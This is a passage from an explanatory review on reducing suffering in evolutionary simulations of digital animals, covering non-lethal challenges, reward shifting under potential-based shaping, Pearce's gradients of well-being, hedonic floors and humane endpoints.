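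Enemies can evolve even if a designer leaves them out at the start. In the experiment described in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, all the parasitic RNA molecules descended from a single host RNA. Tierra's parasites also evolved from ordinary organisms. A designer can prevent direct attacks by leaving out any action that harms another organism, but theft and exploitation are harder to rule out.

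### Predators that follow a script

A scripted predator follows a few fixed rules, such as chasing the nearest prey, and almost certainly feels nothing. Using scripted predators prevents hunger and injury in predators, but predators are usually a small minority, about 6% of the animals in Kanagawa and Doya's standard runs. Most of the possible suffering is in the prey, which may still fear a scripted predator. Removing prey painlessly when they are caught would at least spare them from being eaten alive.

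The choice of predator script affects the results. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) simulated prey whose movements combined six tendencies. Three kept the flock together without collisions, and the others were dodging sideways, fleeing directly away from the predator and wiggling. The researchers evolved the strength of each tendency against four scripts, with five trials each. The most prey survived when the predator aimed for the centre of the group, where there may be no animal, and the fewest when it chased the nearest one. Prey evolved to escape individually when the predator aimed for the centre, but mostly kept flocking under the other three scripts. A biologist who used only one script could easily mistake its effects for a general fact about predators.

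Letting the scripts evolve might help. Each predator could inherit a few numbers that set its speed, range of vision and preferred target, and the program could copy the scripts that catch the most prey. The prey would then face opponents that evolve in response to them, unlike the fixed and replayed parasites. Nobody knows whether such simple predators would make prey evolve as far as predators with full brains would.

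The program could also save and reuse old scripts. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash each other in a shared memory. A language model wrote and modified the warriors, which first evolved against 294 human-written opponents, one opponent at a time. For 96% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but a single warrior beat or tied only 28% of them on average.

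In a second experiment, each new warrior competed against the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the warriors improved against human-written opponents they had never met. Competing against up to ten earlier winners instead of one also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors by 77%. The earlier winners never changed, so a growing collection of fixed opponents was enough to produce more general skill. In a simulation of animals, the fixed opponents could be saved scripts of past predators.

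A collection of saved predators may bias estimates of how much evolutionary outcomes vary. Warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits. But if saved predators make simulated histories more alike than natural predators would, the researcher will underestimate how much evolution can vary.

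### Contests, territories and capture with release

Animals can also compete without killing or injuring each other. A scoring rule from Core War could be adapted for this. At every time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness, so if one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 units and its rival gets 1.5. Simulated animals could similarly race, hide or search for objects, with their scores determining how many offspring they have. Programs have become very strong at chess and Go through self-play, in which they compete against versions of themselves and losing involves no injury or death.

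Such contests could be efficient. Suppose the program puts organisms in groups of three and breeds only the best of each group. If running speed alone decides the result, the parents average 0.85 standard deviations faster than the population, close to the 0.88 assumed earlier for starvation. The reference example would need 30,000 newborns per generation instead of 100,000. If the losers also lived to step 100, exposure would be 300,000 units, less than half the original 712,000.

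Competition for mates or territory could have the same effect in a more natural setting. The world might contain 10,000 breeding sites, and organisms without one could still eat but not breed. Because rivals also evolve, the selection pressure would keep changing. It would probably favor assessing opponents, holding territory and attracting mates, but not spotting camouflaged predators. No digital evolution experiment appears to have tested how well such contests replace predators. The contests could also harm the losers, since a social animal that is repeatedly defeated might be miserable even if its rivals cannot injure it.

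Capture with release would preserve more of the hunt. The predator would get credit for a catch, and the prey would lose its stored food and reappear somewhere safe. In Wagner and colleagues' simulation, prey bred about every 100 time units and the program removed them at 500. An animal that lost a half-full store would therefore have about half an offspring fewer, and one that died at age 250 would have about two and a half fewer. On these figures, five captures with release would put as much selection pressure on prey as one death halfway through life.

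But an animal that is caught five times may be terrified each time, and if it remembers being caught, it could live in fear for much longer than one that died the first time. Capture with release is therefore more attractive if the program stops the chase early, or if being caught is no worse than losing a game of tag. The measure also creates an odd ecology, because a predator can catch the same animal repeatedly, and successful hunting no longer reduces the prey population.

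### Scarcity that limits births instead of causing hunger

In Wagner and colleagues' simulation, food shortages delayed reproduction but didn't cause starvation. A designer could do the same by giving every organism enough food to stay healthy and making it collect extra food in order to breed. If the world produces F units of extra food per step, each offspring costs B units and each organism lives L steps, the population settles at

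N = F × L / B

For example, 500 units of extra food per step would support 2,500 organisms if each offspring required 20 units and each organism lived 100 steps. In a larger population, each organism would find less extra food and have fewer offspring, so the population would shrink as organisms died of old age, without any starving. Whether an organism would look for extra food without unpleasant hunger depends on how its motivation works.

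In the reference example, this would mean 10,000 newborns per generation, all of which live to step 100. Early deaths would disappear, and exposure would fall by 86%, to 100,000 units.

Selection might be weaker, though. Suppose the amount of extra food an organism collects depends only on its running speed and has a standard deviation of 30% of the average. If the number of offspring is proportional to this food and heritability is 0.4, average speed increases by 0.12 standard deviations per generation, about a third of the 0.35 achieved under starvation. If the number of offspring is instead proportional to the cube of the food, the increase is about 0.31. A designer can therefore recover most of the lost rate of evolution by giving the best foragers many more offspring, although there are also fewer mutations because fewer organisms are born.

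Guaranteed food removes some adaptations entirely. An animal that cannot starve gains nothing from being able to survive longer without food, and storing food helps it only if it can use the store to breed. Changes in the food supply can also affect how populations diverge. In a model by Tachikawa (2008, *Fluctuation Induces Evolutionary Branching in a Mathematical Model of Ecosystems*), a population adapted to a steady supply split into distinct groups when the supply began to fluctuate. Cooper and Lenski (2010, *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments*) evolved 42 populations of bacteria for 2,000 generations on different patterns of sugars and found that fluctuating environments made replicate populations diverge.

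This matters for estimating the spread of outcomes, because a simulation with a constant food supply may produce histories that are too similar. The designer could keep the fluctuations but apply them only to the extra food. Good years would then bring more births than bad years, and a bad year would still favour organisms that could breed on a different food.

### Novelty and worlds that grow harder

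Some evolutionary methods don't need organisms to compete. Novelty search rewards an organism for behaving differently from those before it. The usual measure is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours seen so far. Lehman and Stanley (2008) found that novelty search solved hard mazes in nearly every attempt, while rewarding progress towards the exit almost always failed because the most direct route led to dead ends.

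Novelty search preserves exploration, but it also rewards new ways of starving or getting hurt. It can also fail to find useful behaviours when most possible behaviours are useless, for example when robots in a maze experiment can wander outside the maze. Lehman and Stanley later added a minimal criterion that an organism must meet before it can breed. In a humane simulation, such a criterion could also exclude organisms that show signs of distress.

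Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, used a minimal criterion without novelty search in a world called Chromaria. Each creature had to find a place where the ground's colours resembled its own and plant itself there. There were no predators, and creatures did not compete directly because every one that succeeded got an offspring. Successful creatures became part of the ground, which gave later ones new colours to match.

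Soros and colleagues made 50 runs, varying how strict the criterion for breeding was. Creatures diversified in an orderly way when the criterion was moderate, but evolution stagnated when the criterion was very strict or when every creature could breed. This suggests that selection can be too harsh or too gentle for open-ended evolution, at least in this simulated world. Challenges can also keep changing without an enemy, because each generation alters the world for the next.

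*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) extends this to two populations by evolving mazes together with the programs that navigate them. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains, a program had to solve at least one maze to breed, and at least one program had to be able to solve each maze. The mazes and programs became more complex together in a single run. According to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), Stanley also found that limiting resources, a form of scarcity that does not require hunger, made programs explore other mazes, and that the mazes became more varied and difficult.

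Requiring that at least one animal solve each maze rules out impossible mazes, but still allows mazes that 999 out of 1,000 animals fail. If failure is frustrating or painful, a designer could reduce suffering by requiring that at least half the population succeed, though harder environments would probably arise more slowly.

These mazes still select for perception and planning, but they lack an opponent that benefits from defeating the animal, as a predator does. An animal that evolved in them might navigate well but be unable to recognise deception or notice something following it.

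### Whether the challenge has to kill

The evidence does not show that evolution needs lethal enemies to produce complex behaviour. Zaman and colleagues' parasites worked by slowing their hosts' reproduction, and Lenski and colleagues obtained the same complex function by rewarding simpler steps. Chromaria and the coevolving mazes also kept producing new forms without predators. But the fixed and replayed parasites were less effective than evolving ones, so any replacement for predators should adapt to the prey if possible.

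None of these studies compares a lethal opponent with a non-lethal one that is otherwise identical. Avida would suit this comparison well. One set of predators could kill their prey, while another could take enough stored food to reduce the prey's offspring by the same number. If the prey evolved equally complex behaviour in both cases, the case for including deaths in later and more detailed simulations would be much weaker. Avida's organisms are so simple that the experiment would raise little concern about suffering.

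That simplicity also limits what we can learn from the existing results. In Wagner and colleagues' experiment, "intelligence" means that about 9% of a program's instructions used information from its sensors, which is far from planning a route or understanding what another animal intends. Complex minds may evolve only under threats that simple programs cannot represent, but there is also no evidence that predators would be enough to produce such minds. *Autoverse* (2024) observes that learning in competitive and artificial-life worlds has generally stopped at a low level of ability, and suggests that this is partly because the worlds are too simple.

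If the goal is a capable mind, it therefore seems reasonable to start with non-lethal challenges and add predators only if progress stops. Removing predators and famine makes the spread of outcomes harder to estimate, because a substitute could change how often some outcomes occur even if every outcome remains possible.

### Questions about real ecosystems

Biologists who study real ecosystems often can't replace predators and food shortages with something else, because those are what they are studying. A simulation without predators can't show how hunting regulates prey numbers, why predator and prey populations rise and fall together, or how losing a top predator affects the plants its prey eat. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated populations went through large cycles lasting roughly a million time steps when predators were present, and smaller, faster cycles when there were only pitfalls. A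 simulation with guaranteed food can't be used to study how animals adapt to starvation, or how famine causes migrations and extinctions.

Some of these questions also involve fear. Kanagawa and Doya cite field research that links fear responses in wildlife to declining populations, and mathematical models in which strong fear makes populations more stable. A scripted predator might be enough for studying how often frightened animals stop feeding, since the prey can still respond to it. It would not help in studying how predators evolve, or how hungry predators change their behaviour when prey become rare.

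Some real ecosystems have few or no predators, and a simulation of these may be more accurate without predators. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that finches on the Galápagos, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. A researcher could study how such birds diversify without simulating predation, but would still have to decide how to handle droughts.

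## Replacing pain with degrees of well-being

An animal has to respond to danger and hunger, but it may not have to feel bad to do so. The philosopher David Pearce proposes gradients of well-being, a form of motivation in which every state is pleasant and an animal prefers the more pleasant ones. If this worked in a simulation, designers could remove the suffering while keeping the predators and droughts, along with the adaptations they produce.

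### Pearce's proposal

Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) called for using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. His main argument for gradients of well-being appears in HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of later talks. He argues that intelligent behaviour requires sensitivity to differences, and that an animal's "absolute point on a hedonic scale" is not critical. Feelings that range from 5 to 15 can carry the same information as feelings from −5 to 5. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, for example, a prey animal might get a reward of −5 when it sees a predator and 0 otherwise. A designer who followed Pearce could change these rewards to 5 and 10.

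Pearce does not recommend uniform bliss, such as constant electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. An animal that feels equally good whatever happens has no reason to respond to its surroundings or raise its young, so selection would work against it.

In the interview *Should we eliminate the human ability to feel pain?*, Dvorsky (2012) asked Pearce how people would avoid injury without pain. Pearce answered that a dip in bodily well-being could act as the warning. He responded to the worry that a dip would motivate too weakly by saying that lovers respond to changes in pleasure without ever ceasing to enjoy themselves. This is good evidence that small differences can guide behaviour when nothing is urgent, but weak evidence that they would be enough for an animal fleeing from a lion. His more radical option was a smart prosthesis that automatically pulls a hand away from a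 hot stove. In a simulation, the equivalent would be a reflex that the programmer writes into the body.

Pearce developed these ideas for living animals, and he doubts that digital ones can feel anything. In an anniversary interview in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he argues that a mind exists only where many tiny elements of experience combine into one, and that brains achieve this through quantum effects that digital computers cannot use. On this view, even a complete emulation of a brain would feel nothing. He calls this a minority view and suggests testing it by looking for signs of quantum interference in the nervous system. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he writes that there is no more evidence for consciousness in simulated people than for wetness in simulated hurricanes. He also doubts that advanced descendants who could recreate the suffering of the past would choose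 to do so.

If Pearce is right, simulations of evolution need no welfare measures. He says his project "would be transformed" if he is wrong, but he doesn't work out how. Applying gradients of well-being to simulated organisms therefore extends his proposal.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning provides a way to check whether moving the whole scale upwards changes behaviour. A learner estimates the value V of each option by adding up the rewards it expects, with later rewards counting for less:

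V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a designer adds a constant c to every reward and the task never ends, the value becomes

V + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = V + c/(1 − γ)

Pearce's argument can be stated mathematically. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every reward raises the value of every option by 1,000. Options worth 40 and 25 become worth 1,040 and 1,025. The first is still better by 15, so the learner makes the same choice.

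The argument fails if the task can end. Suppose a learner can reach a goal in 2 steps or in 5, with a reward of −1 per step and no discount. The short route is better, with a total of −2 against −5. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, each step yields 1, and the long route is better, with a total of 5 against 2. The learner now takes the long route because each step is rewarded instead of penalized, and reaching the goal ends the rewards.

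Adding a constant to every reward can change how organisms behave in a simulation of evolution, because an organism that dies loses all its later rewards. Suppose an animal expects to live another 50 steps with an average reward of 0.1, so its future is worth 5. It can cross open ground to reach food worth another 5, but predators kill one in ten of the animals that try. Crossing is worth 0.9 × (5 + 5) = 9, so the animal goes. After the designer adds 2 to every step, its future is worth 105 if it stays and 0.9 × (105 + 5) = 99 if it crosses, so it stays hidden. A population of such animals would be unusually timid, and a researcher might wrongly attribute this to the predators.

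### Repairing the shift

One fix is to keep giving the bonus after the task ends. If a learner that takes the short route still gets 2 for each of the three steps it saved, its total is 8 and the long route's is 5, which keeps the original gap of 3.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

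F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the potentials in between cancel out, so only those at the two ends affect the total. In the route example, suppose the start has a potential of −10 and the goal 0. Both routes then gain 10, which brings the total to 8 for the short route and 5 for the long one. The designer can also choose the potentials along the way to spread this bonus evenly, at 5 per step on the short route and 2 on the long one. After the penalty for walking, each step yields 4 on the short route and 1 on the long one. Every step is now positive, and the learner still prefers the short route.

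Adding a constant is a special case of this method. If every living state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ), the formula adds exactly c per step. Death has a potential of 0, so the last step adds a lump sum of c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c forever. The dead organism doesn't experience this sum, which is a correction to the learning rule that keeps the raised scale from making survival seem more valuable than before.

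Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus can lead to worse choices unless the designer knows more about the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program that learned to ride a bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away. With a potential, the program would have lost the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moved away again.

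Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also safe, and a designer could do this to shrink pains instead of moving them above zero. But many learning programs choose partly at random, favouring the better options. Under one common rule, if two options differ by 3 in expected reward, the program picks the better one 95% of the time. If the designer divides all rewards by 100, the difference falls to 0.03 and the program picks the better option only 51% of the time, unless the designer reduces the randomness by the same factor.

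These guarantees apply to the best possible behaviour, which an animal may not live long enough to learn. Suppose a young animal assumes that every feeding patch is worth 0 until it has tried it, and always goes to the patch that looks best. If patch A yields −3 and patch B yields −1, the animal tries A, finds it worse than expected, tries B, and settles there. If the designer adds 4 to both rewards, the animal tries A, gets 1, and stays because it still assumes B is worth 0. It never learns that B now yields 3.

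The solution is to also raise the animal's expectations at birth. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that potential-based bonuses have the same effect on learning as changing the learner's initial estimates. A learner with bonuses and one with suitably adjusted estimates make the same updates, and under many rules for choosing actions their behaviour is indistinguishable.

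### Whether reward is the same as feeling

In Wiewiora's result, a learner that gets only positive rewards and one that gets negative rewards learn and act alike. This suggests that replacing negative rewards with positive ones need not change behaviour, but it also makes the welfare argument harder to defend, because it is hard to be confident that the first learner is happy and the second miserable.

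Even if some quantity in a learning program does correspond to felt valence, it need not be the reward. It might be the value, meaning how well the organism expects things to go from now on. It might also be the prediction error, which measures whether things are going better or worse than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Adding c to every reward raises r by c. Once the learner has adjusted, it also raises V(s) and V(s′) by c/(1 − γ) each, and the three changes cancel out exactly.

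| If feeling depends on | Adding c to every reward | Dividing every reward by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Improves it by c | Reduces it to 1% |
| Expected future reward | Improves it by c/(1 − γ) | Reduces it to 1% |
| Prediction error | Makes no lasting difference | Reduces it to 1% |

Dividing every reward signal by a number such as 100 seems safer, though it would shrink the signals for pleasure as much as those for pain. It may not make pain less intense, however, because the intensity of a pain may depend on how completely it dominates everything else in the animal's mind, and division leaves the relative strength of the signals unchanged.

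In the reference example, replacing pain with degrees of well-being would, if it worked perfectly, cut exposure from 712,000 units per generation to zero without changing how many organisms live or die. If there is a 50% chance that moving the scale changes what they feel, the expected exposure is 356,000 units. Painless deletion at step 30 would leave 370,000 units, and a designer could use both measures.

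### People with little or no pain

Pearce told Dvorsky that certain mutations in the SCN9A gene stop people from feeling pain, while other variants make them unusually sensitive or insensitive to it. People born unable to feel pain risk many health problems, have to lead sheltered lives, and, in his view, would not survive on the African savannah. Dvorsky mentions studies that found they die younger than other people.

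This is strong evidence that pain is useful, but it doesn't test Pearce's proposal, because these people lack the warning pain gives and have nothing in its place. Pearce thinks it would be unwise to abolish pain yet, and suggests that parents choose low-pain gene variants for their children instead. The equivalent in a simulation would be to weaken pain first and check whether the animals still avoid injury.

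Pearce is more encouraged by people who are nearly always happy but still respond to events. He and Joy discuss Jo Cameron, who has an unusually high baseline of well-being. He thinks researchers should study her for hidden drawbacks. After an operation, she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, and the only painkiller she took in hospital was paracetamol. Her case shows that happiness and very little pain can occur together, but not that dips in her happiness protect her body. A wild animal that felt so little pain after an injury might not rest long enough to heal.

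The Pain Project asks whether natural selection could have produced ways of avoiding injury that work as well as pain but are not unpleasant. It mentions pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognise pain but are not bothered by it. The condition might show that pain can exist without being unpleasant or motivating. But if the unpleasantness and the motivation disappear together, a designer who removes the unpleasantness will have to supply the motivation in some other way.

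Gao and Edelman (2016) offer some indirect evidence in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*. They simulated 400 foraging agents whose "happiness" rose when they found food and influenced how far they explored. One group gave rises in happiness four times as much weight as falls, and the other did the reverse. After each generation, the most successful half reproduced. The first group did better in all four environments when they contained only food, but the second did better in all four when 70% of the items were poisonous.

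Agarwal and Edelman later cited this line of work as evidence that positive feelings alone motivate less well than a mixture of positive and negative ones. The experiment supports this only in part, because every agent responded to both rises and falls. It may even support Pearce's view, since a fall need not go below zero. An agent explored further when its motivation exceeded an average of its past motivation. Under Gao and Edelman's equations, raising every agent's happiness by the same amount would therefore leave their actions unchanged. Harsh environments seem to require sensitivity to things getting worse, which gradients of well-being can provide.

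### Whether emergencies need intense feeling

Researchers were still debating in 2026 whether urgent threats require intense suffering. Those who think so argue that extreme pain reliably overrides every other motive. An animal in a predator's jaws has to stop caring about food and mates immediately, and mild discomfort might not be enough to make it do so. Degrees of pain could also help a long-lived animal tell a small risk from a serious one.

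Others reply that an alarm only needs to be stronger than competing signals. If an animal acts on its strongest signal, and hunger, thirst and desire never exceed a strength of 8, it will always respond to a predator alarm of 9, and an alarm of 900 would work no better. Many simple organisms also escape threats through reflexes that probably involve no feeling. An animal can distinguish grades of danger through many fine levels of mild feeling instead of a few extreme ones.

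Extreme pain may have evolved simply because it does not harm an animal's fitness. If two starving creatures both put finding food above everything else and behave identically, selection cannot favour either, even if one is in mild discomfort and the other in agony. The agony would be a disadvantage if it used up resources or if false alarms were common, since an animal that often panics needlessly eats less. In living animals, prolonged distress also disrupts feeding, growth and reproduction, which creates some selection pressure to limit it.

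A simulation may have no limit on how bad a feeling can get. Storing −900 takes no more memory than storing −9, and a digital animal has no immune system for stress to damage unless somebody programs one. If rewards can mutate, extreme negative values could spread by chance, or because they are a simple way to make sure an animal flees. A designer could instead add a reflex or a fixed rule that puts escape first, so that the animal flees without needing an extreme feeling. On a scale with only pleasant values, such as 0 to 10, the designer also needs to reserve part of the range for emergencies, because the sight of a predator can't stand out if everyday choices use the whole range.

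### Keeping negative feelings but preventing suffering

Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, follow the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in regarding suffering as a negative feeling that a conscious self identifies with and cannot escape. A designer could therefore prevent suffering by removing the feeling, the self, or the self's identification with the feeling.

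In "Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering", Agarwal and Edelman reject removing negative feelings, because a system has to prefer achieving its goals to failing at them. This does not by itself count against Pearce's proposal, since his animals would still have such preferences. Agarwal and Edelman also think that a useful conscious system needs a model of itself. They mainly suggest making the system identify with awareness in general, as some experienced meditators report doing. Pain would still occur and guide behaviour, but no self would experience it as its own. Engineers would build in a constant background signal of wakefulness and train the system to attend to it.

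This seems difficult to do in simulated evolution. A designer could not teach meditation to 100,000 fish in every generation, and a state installed in the first generation might not last. Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether their methods would prevent suffering without reducing performance. They also suggest widening the system's self-model to include the part that issues rewards as well as the part that acts. They think this might dilute suffering, because the system would directly perceive what causes it.

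Agarwal and Edelman's most practical suggestion for a simulation is to switch the self-model off during routine activity and let simple "sentinel" programs restart it when the system faces danger or a difficult choice. However, dangerous moments are also the most likely to hurt. If organisms in the reference example were conscious only during the last two steps before an early death, exposure would fall from 712,000 units to 360,000. But Agarwal and Edelman say that the self-model is needed mainly for development and learning new skills, and most of the organisms die young. If every organism had to be conscious for its first 30 steps, and survivors were never conscious after that, exposure would fall by only 10%, to 642,000.

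### Getting used to a higher level

People tend to adapt to good and bad fortune. Pearce mentions studies suggesting that people left quadriplegic by an accident were typically about as happy six months later as they had been before it. If simulated organisms adapt in the same way, higher rewards will soon stop feeling better.

In 2007, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker published an evolutionary explanation of why happiness depends on expectations. *The pursuit of happiness*, a 2022 paper, describes a similar result. This result assumes that an animal can feel only a limited range of happiness and can't distinguish levels that are very close together. Suppose it can tell apart 100 levels, and meals vary in value from 0 to 1,000 units. On a fixed scale, each level covers 10 units. If today's meals are all worth between 500 and 520, the animal can barely tell them apart. If the scale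 shifts to cover only that range, each level covers 0.2 units, and the animal can choose well. Evolution therefore favours happiness that depends on what the animal expects.

A programmer could remove this pressure toward habituation by letting simulated animals distinguish millions of levels of well-being. But *The pursuit of happiness* also finds that relative happiness helps an agent learn, whatever the agent's limitations, so habituation might evolve anyway.

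In a simple model, feeling equals r − e, where r is the reward and e is the expected reward, and e closes a tenth of the gap to r at each step. If the designer raises every reward by 10 and expectations start at the old level, the improvement in feeling shrinks to 3.5 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30. By then, most organisms in the reference example are about to die. Worse, if an organism has come to expect a reward of 10 and receives 5, its feeling is −5, even though the reward is well above zero.

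Pearce proposes keeping the process of adaptation but raising the level of feeling to which an animal returns. In the model, feeling would be b + r − e, where b is this baseline. With a baseline of 10, a disappointment of 8 still leaves the organism at 2. But if b has no effect on behaviour, selection will not maintain it. Mutations that change b by about 0.1 each generation would typically move it by about 3 in either direction over 1,000 generations. The designer could keep b out of the genome, though a population may evolve ways around an externally imposed limit.

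If the baseline b changes nothing else in the organism, including its behaviour, it is doubtful that b changes how the organism feels. Pearce says that very happy people respond to more kinds of reward and explore more, so a baseline that resembled human happiness would probably also change what the simulated animals do, and therefore how they evolve.

### The objection to contentment by design

Even if gradients of well-being worked, it might be wrong to create animals that are content to starve. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) discusses a talking cow in a comic novel. The cow's greatest wish is to be eaten. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that its makers have wronged it, even though it consents and doesn't suffer, because it has as much moral worth as the diners but was designed to value its life less than their meal.

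"Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" proposes that any AI with human-like moral status should have an appropriate sense of its own value, and the time and opportunity to question the values it starts with. The paper also considers a harder case, Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that dives into the Sun for science and feels ecstatic as it dissolves. It contrasts Sun Probe with a probe whose choice of the same mission is more fully its own, because that probe grew up among robot parents and considered other careers first.

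The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that creating willing servants is not wrong if they enjoy their work and their desires would survive careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that servants whose wishes depend entirely on someone else's have not really thought about what to value.

The objection seems weak for most simulated animals. A fish can't reflect on its worth however it feels, so making it happier doesn't take away an opportunity to do so. Schwitzgebel and Garza limit their two policies to AI with human-like abilities, and they are unsure whether even their precautionary rule about unclear moral status should extend to AI comparable to other vertebrates. An animal with gradients of well-being also differs from the cow because it doesn't want to die. It still prefers food to hunger and safety to danger, and acts on those preferences.

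The objection becomes more serious if the simulation produces minds like ours. Such a being might learn that its makers had arranged for it to feel fine while its children starved, and reasonably resent this. Making it feel pain instead would hardly be better. Schwitzgebel and Garza also want designers to avoid anything that a reasonable moral theory condemns as a gross wrong, such as needlessly creating lives with much more suffering than joy. A designer could give the being good conditions as well as good feelings, and let it examine and change its own motivation.

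Replacing pain with degrees of well-being may also make researchers less careful. Researchers can notice a fault in the program, such as one that leaves a whole region without food, from the animals' distress. If the fault only makes the animals slightly less cheerful than usual, researchers may not investigate.

### What research would lose

An engineer who wants a capable design should lose little by replacing pain with degrees of well-being, provided that the bonuses follow Ng and colleagues' rule and the animals' initial expectations match them. Errors in these adjustments matter more to someone estimating how much outcomes vary between runs. For example, if raised rewards make animals slightly too cautious, they may colonise new habitats less often in every run.

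Replacing pain with degrees of well-being would limit research on pain the most. After an injury, the area around the wound becomes more sensitive, which protects it. Many animals may also have a background pain that persists even at rest, along with tiredness and low mood, and biologists are unsure what this is for. Letting such a state evolve in a simulation could help them find out, but not if the designer has ruled out unpleasant states. If Kanagawa and Doya's program had allowed only positive rewards, they could not have seen a negative reward evolve for the sight of a predator. They could still have measured how much less rewarding that sight became than an empty view.

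Studies of real animals face a further difficulty, because fear and pain affect an animal's body as well as its choices. A frightened animal may grow more slowly and have fewer young even if it always makes the right decision. Designers can add these effects as separate rules, such as a 5% reduction in growth after each encounter with a predator. They would need field data to set the figure, and such rules could not show how the link between fear and growth evolved.

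## Setting a lower limit on how bad experience can get

A designer who keeps unpleasant feelings in a simulation can still try to prevent the worst ones with a hedonic floor, a lower limit on how bad any organism's experience can become. Animals above the floor still feel hunger, fear and pain, so they should behave more naturally than animals that feel only degrees of pleasure. The main difficulty is that a program can only limit numbers, and nobody knows which numbers in a simulated brain correspond to feelings. Evolution may also change which numbers those are.

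### Clipping and compressing distress

Suppose a single number measures how an organism feels, and that a thorn bush produces a signal of −3 and a predator −8. The simplest way to set a lower limit is to clip the signal, so that anything below −2 becomes −2. The bush and the predator then feel the same, and the organism cannot tell which is worse. If it has to pass one of them and chooses at random, the danger it meets averages −5.5 on the original scale. Without the limit, it could choose the bush, at −3.

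A designer could instead compress the range by dividing every signal by 5. The bush becomes −0.6 and the predator −1.6, so the order survives. But nervous systems are noisy. If each reading contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ranking two dangers wrongly is

P = Φ(−g/√2)

Here g is the gap between the two signals, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Compressing the gap from 5 to 1 raises the error rate from about 0.02% to 24%. An animal could regain its accuracy by averaging 25 readings of each danger, but most organisms in the reference example live for only 30 steps. If the noise enters before the division, the division shrinks it too, and the animal loses no accuracy.

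Dividing every signal by 5 also sets no lower limit, because a signal of −50 still becomes −10. A curve that levels off, such as f(x) = 2x/(2 + |x|), keeps the signals in the same order and never goes below −2, but it gives severe dangers nearly the same value.

| Method | Signal of −3 | Signal of −8 | Signal of −50 | Chance of misranking −3 and −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −3 | −8 | −50 | 0.02% |
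| Clip at −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Divide by 5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −10 | 24% |
| Curve that levels off at −2 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.9 | 39% |

An animal may have several bad feelings at once. If the program limits their total to −2, a starving animal already at −2 feels no worse when a predator appears, so it has no motive to flee. Limiting each feeling to −2 separately avoids this, but then four feelings can add up to −8.

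If what the animal feels is the total reward it expects in the future, that total needs a lower limit too. With a discount factor of 0.99, an animal that expects −2 at every future step values its future at −200, although no single step is worse than −2.

In the reference example, clipping the intensity of suffering at 2 would reduce exposure from 712,000 units per generation to 388,000, close to the 370,000 that painless deletion at step 30 achieves. Nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from ordinary life at an intensity of 1, which clipping doesn't change. Dividing all intensities by 5 would reduce exposure much further, to about 142,000 units, if feelings shrink along with the signal. Someone most concerned with preventing agony might still prefer clipping, because it limits the worst moment of every life.

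### Virtual painkillers

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recommends giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation, because the emulations may feel whatever the original animals do. He told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that virtual painkillers could be much better than real ones because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

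Removing the pain system and adding a painkiller affect evolution differently. An animal with no pain system has to avoid injury in some other way. With a painkiller, the program can leave pain in place until it no longer helps the animal survive. For example, it could block an animal's pain signals once a predator's jaws have closed and escape is no longer possible. The animal would still have every reason to flee until then. But the program has to detect when escape has become impossible, and prey that sometimes break free at the last moment may need the pain to keep struggling.

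Painkillers also leave other kinds of suffering untreated. Ars Technica points out that the idea assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. Fear, hunger, exhaustion and boredom might need separate treatment. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg called for a high quality of life for emulated animals as well as pain relief.

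An organism that evolved in a simulation has no known pain pathways to block, so researchers would first have to work out which of its signals, if any, correspond to pain.

### Humane endpoints

A program could also pause or end an organism's life when its distress crosses a threshold. Researchers already do something similar with live animals. *Developing Recommendations for Cumulative Endpoints and Lifetime Use for Research Animals* defines a humane endpoint as the earliest point at which researchers can remove an animal from a study without defeating the study's scientific goals. The paper recommends considering everything the animal has been through in the study, not just its current condition. A simulation could keep a running total of each organism's distress and end its life when either the total or the current level became too high.

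European law requires researchers to avoid death as an endpoint as far as possible, but practice varies. According to *A critical review on experimental Streptococcus suis infection in pigs*, only 11 of 68 reviewed studies used their own scoring system for the animals' condition as part of their endpoints.

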